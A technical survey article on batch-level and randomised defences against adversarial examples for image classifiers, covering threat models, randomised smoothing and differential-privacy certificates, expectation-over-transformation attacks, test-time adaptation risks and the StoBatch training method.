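# Batch-level stochastic defences against adversarial examples and how they are certified

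## What is a batch-level stochastic defence?

A batch-level stochastic defence protects a machine-learning classifier against maliciously altered inputs by using a random procedure that involves a group of inputs, or batch. The batch may be the classifier's training data, a few randomly drawn images that the defender mixes into the input, or all the inputs that arrive together at prediction time. Most randomised defences are simpler because they add noise to one input, or transform it at random, without using any others. Using the rest of the batch can give the defender evidence that no single input contains, such as the same odd image arriving fifty times. It can also let an attacker change the prediction on an input they never altered.

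### Adversarial examples, budgets and attackers

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The perturbation budget ε limits the change δ, so the attacker may replace the original image x with x + δ only if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. With the ℓ∞ norm, the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so a budget of 8/255, common in work on small colour images, lets every value move by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. With the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over the whole image.

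The budget is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend assuming a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the parameters and the defence itself. An adaptive attack uses that knowledge against the particular defence. Random testing is no substitute for such an attack, because it can easily miss rare failures that an attacker would search for deliberately. If a system fails once in a billion draws, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure.

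With a randomised defence, it also matters whether the attacker knows the random numbers. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep them secret if the defender draws them afresh at prediction time and the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector added to every output would not qualify, because an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, follow the same convention. Their attacker sees the model and the clean input but chooses the perturbation without knowing the noise. Such an attacker needs a perturbation that works on average over the draws. The expectation over transformation (EOT) attack searches for one by averaging gradients over many draws. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) adds that good perturbations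 are harder to select when success is an average, which is one reason stochastic defences are hard to evaluate.

### Accuracy under attack and certificates

Researchers can support a claim of robustness by attacking the model and reporting its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation at prediction time. For one of them, they measured a robust accuracy of 33.7%, whereas its designers had reported 69.71%.

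The alternative is a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. Zargarbashi and colleagues write it as a yes-or-no function: if cert(x) = 1, then f(x̃) = f(x) for every x̃ within distance r of x. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at radius r. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy at that radius, because an input that fails to certify may still be robust. Randomised smoothing, which predicts the class a model gives most often under random noise, produces certificates that hold with high probability.

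Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, distinguish certificates from claims of robust accuracy by what would refute them. One adversarial example inside the certified radius refutes a certificate, but no single failure refutes a robust accuracy of 60%, which already allows for failure on 40% of inputs. An average can also hide inputs that are much easier to attack than the rest. Jung and Szyller mislabelled 1% of a training set, choosing images close to a decision boundary, and then trained a model with a standard defence. Standard robust accuracy hardly changed. Ordinary attacks succeeded on 36.82% of the correctly classified images, while attacks that pushed the mislabelled images back to their true labels succeeded on 91.10%. Because those images were chosen for their fragility, the second figure does not estimate the risk for typical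 inputs.

Certificates mislead in a different way, because they guarantee only that a prediction stays constant. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a constant prediction need not be correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label with the same confidence is certified on every image, and an adversarial example can also be certified. Experimenters avoid this problem by counting only correct predictions, but the operator of a deployed system usually can't do this without the true labels.

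Some proofs bound an error rate instead of certifying each prediction. Zargarbashi and colleagues, for example, guarantee that on average at most a chosen fraction of future inputs will both pass their check and have a flipped prediction. This guarantee is weaker for any given image and requires an assumption about where the images come from.

### From one input to a batch

A per-input defence is a function F(x; ω), where x is the input and ω is all the random numbers used in the prediction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a typical case, in which the defence rescales a 299 × 299 image to a random size below 331 pixels, then pads it with zeros to 331 × 331, placing the image at a random position. Here ω consists of the size and the position. Together, x and ω determine the prediction, regardless of what else the system is processing.

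In a batch-level defence that uses the batch at prediction time, the answer for input i is F_i(x_1, …, x_n; ω), which may change when another input x_j changes, even if x_i and ω are fixed. The model can therefore classify the same image correctly in one batch and incorrectly in another, and an attacker can cause an error on input i without changing x_i. A certificate for output i must also specify whether the other inputs are fixed, vary at random, or are chosen by the attacker. A certificate for a per-input defence F(x; ω) does not need to specify this, because it holds whatever the rest of the batch contains.

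### Four places where the batch can enter

"Batch-level stochastic defence" has no agreed definition, and related terms are no more settled. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, note that defences which learn from test inputs are also called "test-time adaptation" and "dynamic defenses". Phan, Thai and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, use "stochastic batch" to describe a training method. A broad working definition covers any defence in which randomness acts through a group of inputs, in training or at prediction time. The group can enter such a defence in four places.

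The defender can randomise the training batches. Phan and colleagues add noise to the training data, split it into fixed, non-overlapping batches, and distribute these at random among separate trainers. The finished model classifies one input at a time, so its predictions still have the form F(x; ω).

The defender can combine the input with other images drawn at random. In *Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2019), the classifier receives λx + (1 − λ)x_s instead of x, where x_s is a random clean image, and the defender averages the predictions over many draws. With λ = 0.5, a perturbation of size 8/255 shrinks to 4/255. This defence is on the border between per-input and batch-level. If the defender alone controls the pool of images, one can count x_s as part of ω and call the defence per-input, but the batch notation becomes necessary when an outsider can influence the pool.

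The defender can use batch statistics, normalising a network's activations with the mean and spread of the current test batch. Suppose that four inputs produce activations of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their mean is 3, and subtracting it leaves the first input with −2. If the last activation rises from 6 to 10, the mean becomes 4 and the unchanged first input is left with −3. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) describes a common variant that blends the test-batch mean μ_t with the training mean μ_T as ρμ_t + (1 − ρ)μ_T. The weight ρ ranges from 0, where the other test inputs have no influence, to 1, where the training mean has none. The randomness comes from which inputs share a batch, since normalisation itself draws no random numbers.

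In joint learning or judgement, the defender either updates the model on the whole unlabelled test batch or uses the whole batch to decide which inputs to refuse. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, consider a spammer who finds one image that the classifier gets wrong and submits it repeatedly. Each copy looks normal by itself, but a dense cluster of test inputs with no counterpart in the training data is suspicious, and the defender can decline to classify those inputs.

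### A shared random draw is not dependence on other inputs

If a per-input defence draws one noise pattern ω and adds it to every image in the batch, output i is F(x_i; ω), with the same ω for all i. The defence then tends to succeed or fail on the images together, but changing another input x_j cannot alter output i. Test-batch normalisation has no shared noise, but each output depends on the other inputs. The test that distinguishes the two is whether output i can change when another input changes while ω and x_i stay fixed.

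Sharing a draw nevertheless matters for the batch as a whole. Suppose the defence misclassifies each of 32 inputs with probability 0.1 over its random draws. With independent draws, all 32 predictions are correct with probability 0.9³² ≈ 0.034, so at least one error occurs with probability 96.6%. If the inputs share one draw and the same draws cause errors on all of them, the probability of any error is only 10%, but when an error occurs, all 32 predictions are wrong.

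| | Independent draws | One shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Expected number of errors | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Probability of at least one error | 96.6% | 10% |
| Probability that all 32 are wrong | 10⁻³² | 10% |

Average accuracy does not distinguish the two cases. If we know only that each input fails with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one error could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

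The better arrangement depends on the consequences of a failure. A mail filter that has to stop all 32 malicious attachments is far safer with a shared draw. A system that takes a majority vote over 32 video frames does better with independent draws, because more than half the frames would then fail in only about one in a billion batches.

A single attacker who tries 32 times against fresh, independent draws, with a 10% chance each time, also has a 96.6% chance of succeeding at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that randomness can directly make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. *A Research Agenda* (2019) argues that any fixed model, even one with randomness built in, is a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found a weak point.

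### What the attacker may control

In the classic setting, the attacker perturbs one input within the budget to get it misclassified, and the rest of the batch is clean. When Croce and colleagues test defences that process a full batch, they consider both this attacker and one who influences every image in the batch.

In the case between these extremes, the attacker controls some inputs in the batch and other people submit the rest. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that such an attacker can make a model misclassify other users' unaltered inputs. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) therefore separates the attacker's queries from the benign ones and counts errors only on the benign ones.

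In the game that Chen and colleagues define, the attacker controls the whole batch and moves first, perturbing every test input within the budget. The defender then learns from the perturbed batch, using random numbers drawn after the attacker's move. Over several rounds, the order of the inputs also matters, because an attacker who can pool many inputs and choose the worst order is stronger than one who must pass them on as they arrive. Goldwasser and colleagues set no perturbation budget and let the attacker submit any test inputs, but they also let the defender abstain.

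Results under these different assumptions cannot be compared directly. Suppose defence A keeps a targeted input correct 60% of the time when the attacker controls only that input, and defence B does so 50% of the time when the attacker controls the whole batch. B may well be the stronger defence, because it would score at least 50% against A's weaker attacker, while A could score anywhere from 0% to 60% against B's. This inference from the stronger attacker to the weaker one holds only if both tests count the same errors. An attacker who wants many errors at once has to find a single altered batch that produces them all, and a change that causes one error may correct another.

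Even against the same attacker, predictions can be certified separately or together. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who can poison T of the examples from which a model adapts. Sample-wise certification treats each test prediction separately, assuming that the attacker can use all T poisoned examples against it. Collective certification assumes that the attacker must choose one set of poisoned examples for all the test inputs. Suppose that T = 1 and that two predictions can each be broken, but only by poisoning different examples. Sample-wise certification then cannot certify either prediction, while collective certification can guarantee that at least one survives.

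## What does randomising each input separately achieve?

Randomising each input separately can help a defender in two ways. The defender can average a classifier's predictions over many random draws, which makes them more stable, and with suitable noise the average can be certified. This method has produced certificates for large image classifiers. The defender can also transform each input at random and hope that an attacker who does not know the draw will fail, but attackers have broken most defences of this kind.

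### A certificate from Gaussian noise

Randomised smoothing starts from any base classifier f. The defender adds Gaussian noise ν to the input x, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often:

g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + ν) = c)

Let A be the most likely class, with probability p_A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

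R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The proof asks how badly the worst possible base classifier could behave. A perturbation moves the centre of the noise cloud from x to x + δ. The defender knows that the points f assigns to class A make up a share p_A of the original cloud, but not where those points lie. At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original one is

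exp((δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²)

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst set for the defender is therefore a half-space, made up of the points with the lowest ratios and just large enough to contain a share p_A of the original cloud. Any other set with the same share of the original cloud replaces some of these points with higher-ratio ones, which can only increase its share of the shifted cloud. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, with the two clouds as the hypotheses.

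The edge of this half-space lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ. Moving the centre by ‖δ‖ brings it that much closer to the edge, so class A keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). For the runner-up, the worst set is a half-space on the opposite side, and its probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The prediction cannot change while the first value exceeds the second. Since Φ is increasing, this means

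Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ

and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16. A perturbation of norm 0.5 leaves class A with a probability of at least Φ(1.326) ≈ 0.908. The guaranteed probability falls to one half at norm 1.16, so the certificate does not cover larger perturbations.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size and can itself be random. The input x can be a single image or a whole batch treated as one long vector. No larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, because the half-space classifier has exactly these probabilities and changes its prediction just beyond R.

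A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph. As Cohen and colleagues illustrate, an ℓ2 perturbation of norm 1 could change ten pixels by 80 steps each on the 0–255 scale, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image equally can move each by only about three quarters of a step within a radius of 1.16. The common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 12.2 on such an image, so a smoothing certificate and a robust accuracy measured at 8/255 apply to very different attackers.

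### Estimating the probabilities

The smoothed classifier g is deterministic because its class probabilities do not depend on any particular draw of the noise. But nobody can compute them exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate them from noisy copies of the input.

In the standard procedure, the defender guesses the top class from one set of copies, typically 100, then counts how often f returns that class on a separate set, typically 100,000. A Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact confidence bound for a proportion, converts the count into a lower limit on p_A. The defender sets p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and certifies only if the lower limit is above one half.

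Cohen and colleagues set the failure probability at 0.001 per image. ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 50,000 validation images. If all of them received a certificate, up to 50 certificates could be wrong on average.

Sampling also shrinks the radius. If f returns class A on 99,000 of 100,000 copies, the certified radius in the example is about 1.145 instead of 1.163. With 990 of 1,000 copies, it is only 0.99. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p_A stays just below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Larger radii need more noise, which destroys more of the image.

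A deployed system may skip certification, because prediction alone needs far fewer copies. In the same experiments, predicting from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and certifying took 110 seconds. With 100 copies the predictor abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by making the top two classes almost equally probable, which causes the predictor to abstain even though g's output has not changed.

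### The earlier certificate from differential privacy

The first certificate for an ImageNet classifier came from differential privacy (DP), which was designed to protect people's records in databases. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε_DP, δ_DP)-DP if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one row and any set S of outputs,

P(M(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^{ε_DP} P(M(d′) ∈ S) + δ_DP

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduces PixelDP, a defence that treats an image as a database and its pixels as rows. It replaces "differ in one row" with "differ by at most L in a chosen norm", so the privacy limit becomes a limit on how much an attacker can change the network's output distribution. The network adds noise to the input or to an inner layer, in proportion to L and to how much the preceding layers can amplify a perturbation.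 Later layers cannot weaken the guarantee, because anything computed from a differentially private output is also differentially private.

If M_k(x) is the randomised score of class k, between 0 and 1, PixelDP certifies class k when

E[M_k(x)] > e^{2ε_DP} max_{i≠k} E[M_i(x)] + (1 + e^{ε_DP}) δ_DP

The factor e^{2ε_DP} appears because an attack can lower the top score by a factor of up to e^{ε_DP} and raise another score by up to the same factor, with δ_DP allowing a small further change to each. With ε_DP = 0.5 and δ_DP = 0.01, a top score must exceed 0.57 to meet the condition when the runner-up score is 0.20. Phan and colleagues' method of training on separate noisy batches builds on this condition.

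The DP certificate is valid but loose. For the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and average scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the usual formula for Gaussian noise in DP gives a radius of about 0.28 at best, about a quarter of the 1.16 from the Neyman–Pearson argument. It is loose because it summarises the noise with only two numbers. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) presents the Neyman–Pearson certificate in terms of f-differential privacy, which replaces the two numbers with a curve describing how well any test could tell two inputs apart.

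### Certified accuracy since 2019

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Without an attack, accuracy was 67% at the noise level that was best for radius 0.5 and 44% at the level that was best for radius 3. They trained the base classifier on noisy images, which is essential in practice because ordinary training does not include such heavy noise. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compare training with and without noise on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, standard smoothing certified 41.4% of images with noisy training and 0.8% without it.

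Much of the later progress has come from handling the noise better. In diffusion denoised smoothing, a generative model removes the noise before an ordinary classifier sees the image. The smoothing theorem still applies, with the denoiser and classifier together as f. But the denoiser makes mistakes, so its output differs from the images the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues searched for noise that caused especially harmful mistakes and fine-tuned the classifier on the results (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). Lei, Berner and colleagues instead trained one network to represent clean and noisy versions of an image alike, so that each noisy copy needs only one pass (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025).

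| ImageNet result | Images tested | Noisy copies per image | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 110 s |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing, tested by Lei and colleagues | 500 | 10,000 | 61.0% | 41.4% | 232 s |
| Lei and colleagues, smaller model | 500 | 10,000 | 62.6% | 45.2% | 6 s |
| Lei and colleagues, deeper model | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 101 s |
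| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | – |

The times come from different graphics processors. The method in the last row has the highest certified accuracies and reached 29% at radius 3, but it was tested on 100 images, which leaves a 95% margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. Papers also use different underlying classifiers, which makes their results harder to compare. Lei and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 41.4% at radius 1 for diffusion denoised smoothing, while Hedayatnia and colleagues list 54% for it with a pretrained classifier. Their own method changes only the training and certifies by the same steps as diffusion denoised smoothing, so it probably needs a similar amount of computation.

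Certification still takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. It instead uses a second network to predict the smoothed class probabilities, with a one-time calibration on held-out data to turn those predictions into radii. This kind of calibration normally requires future inputs to resemble the held-out ones, but an attacker can choose inputs that don't.

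Lin and colleagues' recent figures need more caution. They report certifying 58.2% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 in 10.8 seconds each, compared with 45.4% in 123.5 seconds for standard smoothing. Their method replaces the noisy passes with a linear approximation of the network and samples from a distribution fitted to that approximation. The confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the approximation error. On CIFAR-10 without noisy training, they report 85.4% accuracy at radius 0, but the smoothed classifier's accuracy is 8.4% when the noisy copies are actually run. The approximation therefore does not describe the smoothed classifier to which the theorem applies, and its radii are not certificates for that classifier.

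In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) put randomness inside the network and report 55.6% at radius 0.5, but their proof also has a problem. They show that one block of the network can at most double the distance between two inputs, then state the same limit for a stack of blocks. In general, stacking multiplies the limits, so ten blocks could increase the distance by a factor of 1,024. The proof therefore doesn't justify a radius calculated from a factor of 2 for the whole network, although ordinary Gaussian smoothing could still certify the network.

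*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives each pixel its own noise level. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid, which can be thin in some directions even if its volume is large. Its guaranteed ℓ2 radius is the ordinary radius times the smallest pixel multiplier. For example, with multipliers of 0.1 and 10 in two dimensions, the region has the same area as the original circle, but its guaranteed radius is a tenth of the circle's. Comparisons with ordinary smoothing at a fixed ℓ2 radius must use this smaller radius.

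Networks can also be certified at this scale without randomness. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with one to two billion parameters that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. Their certificates are deterministic and need no sampling. On ImageNet, these networks improve certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type.

### Random transformations without a certificate

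Many defences rotate, rescale or otherwise transform an input at random without proving anything about the result. The usual attack on an undefended network is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the classifier's loss and then moves the image back inside the perturbation budget. A random transformation makes each gradient noisy. EOT reduces this noise by averaging over m draws ω₁, …, ω_m before each step:

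x ← Π[x + s · sign((1/m) Σ_j ∇ₓ Loss(F(x; ω_j), y))]

Here F gives the class scores, s is the step size, y is the true label and Π moves the image back inside the budget. An attack with k steps computes k × m gradients.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether attackers need this averaging. They first rotated 1,000 ImageNet images by random angles of up to 90 degrees in either direction and allowed perturbations of 8/255. Attacks using ten steps with five draws each and fifty steps with one draw each both succeeded on every image. They then repeated published attacks on five other defences with one draw per step (m = 1), otherwise changing only settings such as the number and size of the steps. The simpler attacks succeeded 96.1% to 100% of the time, compared with 100% for the originals. Against the random rescaling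 and padding described earlier, 200 gradients per image were enough, compared with 30,000 in the original attack.

An attack with many small steps uses a new random draw at each step, so it already averages over the randomness. Averaging gradients over several draws per step (EOT) helped only when the noise was heavy. Against Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.5, a targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each, and 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each. Neither result contradicts a smoothing certificate, because the budget of 8/255 allows perturbations far larger than the certified radii.

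Stronger randomness makes it harder for the classifier to stay accurate on the transformed images, so defenders usually train it on such images. This training makes the classifier more invariant, meaning that its answer depends less on the random draw. Gao and colleagues proved in a simple model that this invariance removes the protection. The input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class. The undefended classifier uses the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 to x. Training then moves the decision boundary to compensate for the shift, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining randomness.

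Their formulas give the following values for a perturbation budget of 0.5 and added noise of variance 1. The third column shows their measure, which counts only inputs classified correctly before the attack.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of correct answers that survive | Share of all inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
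| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The defence seems to help in the third column, but this apparent benefit disappears as the classifier recovers its accuracy. In the last column, the defence never helps. It causes errors on inputs that were close to the decision boundary, and excluding those inputs from the count makes the remaining ones look more robust. Reporting only attack success on initially correct inputs can therefore make a defence look more effective because of the errors it causes.

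Experiments on a ten-class subset of ImageNet showed the same pattern. One defence applied up to six random transformations in sequence and took a majority vote over 500 predictions. Fine-tuning the model on transformed images raised accuracy above 90%, and attack success rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of σ ≥ 0.3, making the model predict a class chosen by the attacker was almost impossible before fine-tuning and much easier afterwards.

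Noisy training nevertheless improves certified accuracy, as the CIFAR-10 comparison showed. The two findings are compatible because certified accuracy requires f to give the correct answer on most noisy copies, so invariance to noise improves it, whereas the attack experiments measured how hard it is to change predictions at a much larger budget. A classifier confused by noise can be hard to steer towards a particular class even if its predictions are useless.

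### When a random choice of classifier helps

In theory, choosing a classifier at random can improve robustness. Suppose two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, classify every clean input correctly. For each input, one perturbation within the budget fools f₁ and another fools f₂, but none fools both. Either classifier alone has a robust accuracy of 0%. If the defender picks one by coin toss after the attacker has committed to a perturbation, robust accuracy rises to 50%.

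In *Randomization Matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) analysed such choices as a game between a classifier and an attacker that has a perturbation budget and is also penalised for perturbing inputs. They proved that a random mixture can outperform any deterministic classifier on two-class problems, under mild conditions on the data.

That penalty matters because, without it, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack as any given randomised two-class classifier. In the example, a third classifier f₃ could return class 1 whenever f₁ or f₂ does. No perturbation fools both f₁ and f₂, so f₃ is always correct on inputs from class 1. If the classes are equally common, its robust accuracy is therefore at least 50%, as good as the coin toss. For the general case, let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier returns class 1, and consider the deterministic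 classifiers that return class 1 when h(x) exceeds a threshold t. Averaged over all t between 0 and 1, their error under attack equals that of the randomised classifier, so at least one of them does no worse.

Suppose that a successful attack is worth 1 to the attacker and altering an input carries a penalty of 0.6. Attacking the coin toss gains only 0.5 on average, so the attacker leaves every input alone. Attacking f₃ on an input from class 0 gains 1, which exceeds the penalty. A random mixture can therefore deter an attacker who faces a large penalty for each attempt. It does much less against the persistent attacker described earlier, who can retry with little penalty.

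A mixture can also beat every classifier the defender knows how to train, even if a better deterministic one exists in principle. In the example, a defender who has only f₁ and f₂ gains 50 percentage points by randomising, although combining their outputs would gain as much.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They conclude that a certificate cannot show whether someone has tampered with an input, because adversarial examples can be certified too, and that only the absence of a certificate gives an operator reliable information.

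The first conclusion is correct, but the second goes too far when the attacker's budget is known. Suppose a system receives an image x′ with a certified radius of 1.16, and the attacker could have moved it by at most 1.0. The original image must lie within the certified region around x′, so the smoothed classifier gives both images the same class. The operator cannot tell whether there was an attack or whether the class is correct, but knows that any attack within the budget did not change the prediction. Cullen and colleagues themselves accept that the prediction stays constant against an attacker with a known bound.

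The argument is stronger where nothing enforces the bound. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign or rotates an image can easily exceed an ℓ2 norm of 1, and a camera operator cannot measure the distance from an original image they never saw. Even if the bound holds, the best result in the table leaves 36% of images either misclassified or uncertified at radius 1.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where no adversarial example exists, and they recommend disclosing certificates only to trusted users. This is sensible for a service whose model is secret, but it doesn't hinder white-box attackers, who can compute the same certificates themselves.

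## Can noisy training on separate batches certify a classifier?

Training on noisy data does not by itself certify a classifier, but it can prepare the classifier for certification with fresh noise at prediction time. In the stochastic batch mechanism, or StoBatch, Phan and colleagues try to use noise both to keep the training data private and to certify predictions. Their rule for combining noise in two layers is correct, but their privacy proof fails and the certified radii behind their published results are too large.

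### Privacy for records, certificates for pixels

StoBatch uses differential privacy (DP) for two separate guarantees. For the privacy guarantee, which concerns training, the database is the training set, each row is one record, and the randomised output is the learned parameters θ. The privacy budget ε takes the place of ε_DP, with δ_DP = 0. If ε is small, someone who studies the trained model can learn little about any one record.

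The robustness guarantee covers predictions made after training, when θ is fixed and an attacker changes the pixels of one test image. PixelDP gives only this guarantee and, as *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) notes, does not protect training samples.

Neither privacy nor certified robustness implies the other. A network with random, untrained weights contains no information about any training record, yet a tiny change to an image near a decision boundary can flip its prediction. Conversely, smoothing can certify a network that has memorised its training data. The standard private training method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each record's gradient and adds fresh Gaussian noise to every update. In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ghomi and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without DP-SGD, then certified both by Gaussian smoothing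 with σ = 0.25. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 was 9.5% after ordinary training and 3.3% after DP-SGD.

### How StoBatch trains a network

StoBatch splits the network into two parts. The first layers (parameters θ₁) form an auto-encoder, which learns to represent its input compactly and reconstruct it. The remaining layers (parameters θ₂) turn this representation into class scores.

Before training starts, the algorithm draws three vectors of Laplace noise. The vector χ₁ has one entry per pixel, χ₂ has one per unit of the first hidden layer, and χ₃ has one per unit of the last hidden layer. The algorithm then divides the training data into disjoint batches of m records and replaces every image x with

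x̄ = x + χ₁/m

The first hidden layer computes θ₁ᵀx̄ + 2χ₂/m. All images in all batches receive the same χ₁, and each batch keeps the same images throughout training.

To train the auto-encoder, Phan and colleagues replace its reconstruction loss with the first terms of a Taylor series, which turns the loss into a polynomial whose coefficients can be perturbed with noise. They approximate the classification loss in a similar way and separate the part that contains the true labels. They add the noise χ₃/m only to this part, because the rest depends on images that already contain noise.

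The algorithm also trains on adversarial examples. It takes a second batch of noisy images, draws an attack size at random between 0 and 1, and divides the images among several attack algorithms. Each attack changes its noisy images to increase the training loss, computed with the model's predicted class instead of the true label. The attacks don't use the original images, so they add no privacy loss if the noisy images are themselves private.

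To spread the work, StoBatch gives each local trainer two randomly chosen batches, one for ordinary training and one for making adversarial examples. At each step a central server picks q trainers at random and sends them the current parameters. Each trainer returns its gradients ∇_i, and the server updates θ with a learning rate s:

θ ← θ − (s/q) Σ_i ∇_i

The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet experiments set q to 1, so each update used one trainer's gradients and averaging across trainers was not tested. The trainer split its work across several GPUs. With 200-step attacks during training, a CIFAR-10 run took about three days, versus over 30 days for the version that processes batches one after another.

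### How batch size sets the noise

The noise depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that replacing one record can change the coefficients summed over a batch. Phan and colleagues assume that pixels and hidden activations lie between −1 and 1. Replacing a record can then change each pixel by up to 2 and half of each hidden activation by up to 1. With β hidden units, the total change is at most β + 2 for each of the d pixels to reconstruct, so Δ ≤ d(β + 2).

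In an earlier method, *Adaptive Laplace Mechanism* (2017), Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε₁ goes into the batch sum, where ε₁ is part of the privacy budget. StoBatch divides this noise equally among the m records of the batch, so each pixel receives noise of scale

Δ/(mε₁)

Suppose d = 784, the number of pixels in a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, and β = 30. Then Δ ≤ 784 × 32 = 25,088. With a batch size of m = 2,500 and ε₁ = 1, the noise scale is about 10, although pixels only range from −1 to 1. Doubling the batch size would halve the noise scale.

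The networks in the experiments are convolutional, meaning that each hidden unit sees only a small patch of the image. For these, Phan and colleagues take d as the number of pixel positions in a patch and β as the number of hidden units in one feature map, the set of units that apply the same filter across the image. For MNIST this gives Δ = 25 × (196 + 2) = 4,950. They divide the total privacy budget as follows:

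ε = ε₁ + mε₁/Δ + ε₁/γ + ε₂

The second term accounts for the noisy images, the third for the noisy hidden layer and the last for the labels. Because γ depends on the learned weights, the settings determine only a lower limit on the noise.

| Dataset | Batch size m | Δ | Total budget ε | Noise scale per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,499 | 4,950 | 1 | at least 3.3 |
| MNIST | 2,499 | 4,950 | 0.2 | at least 29.8 |
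| CIFAR-10 | 1,851 | 9,504 | 2 | at least 6.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4,500 | 150,822 | 5 | at least 8.6 |

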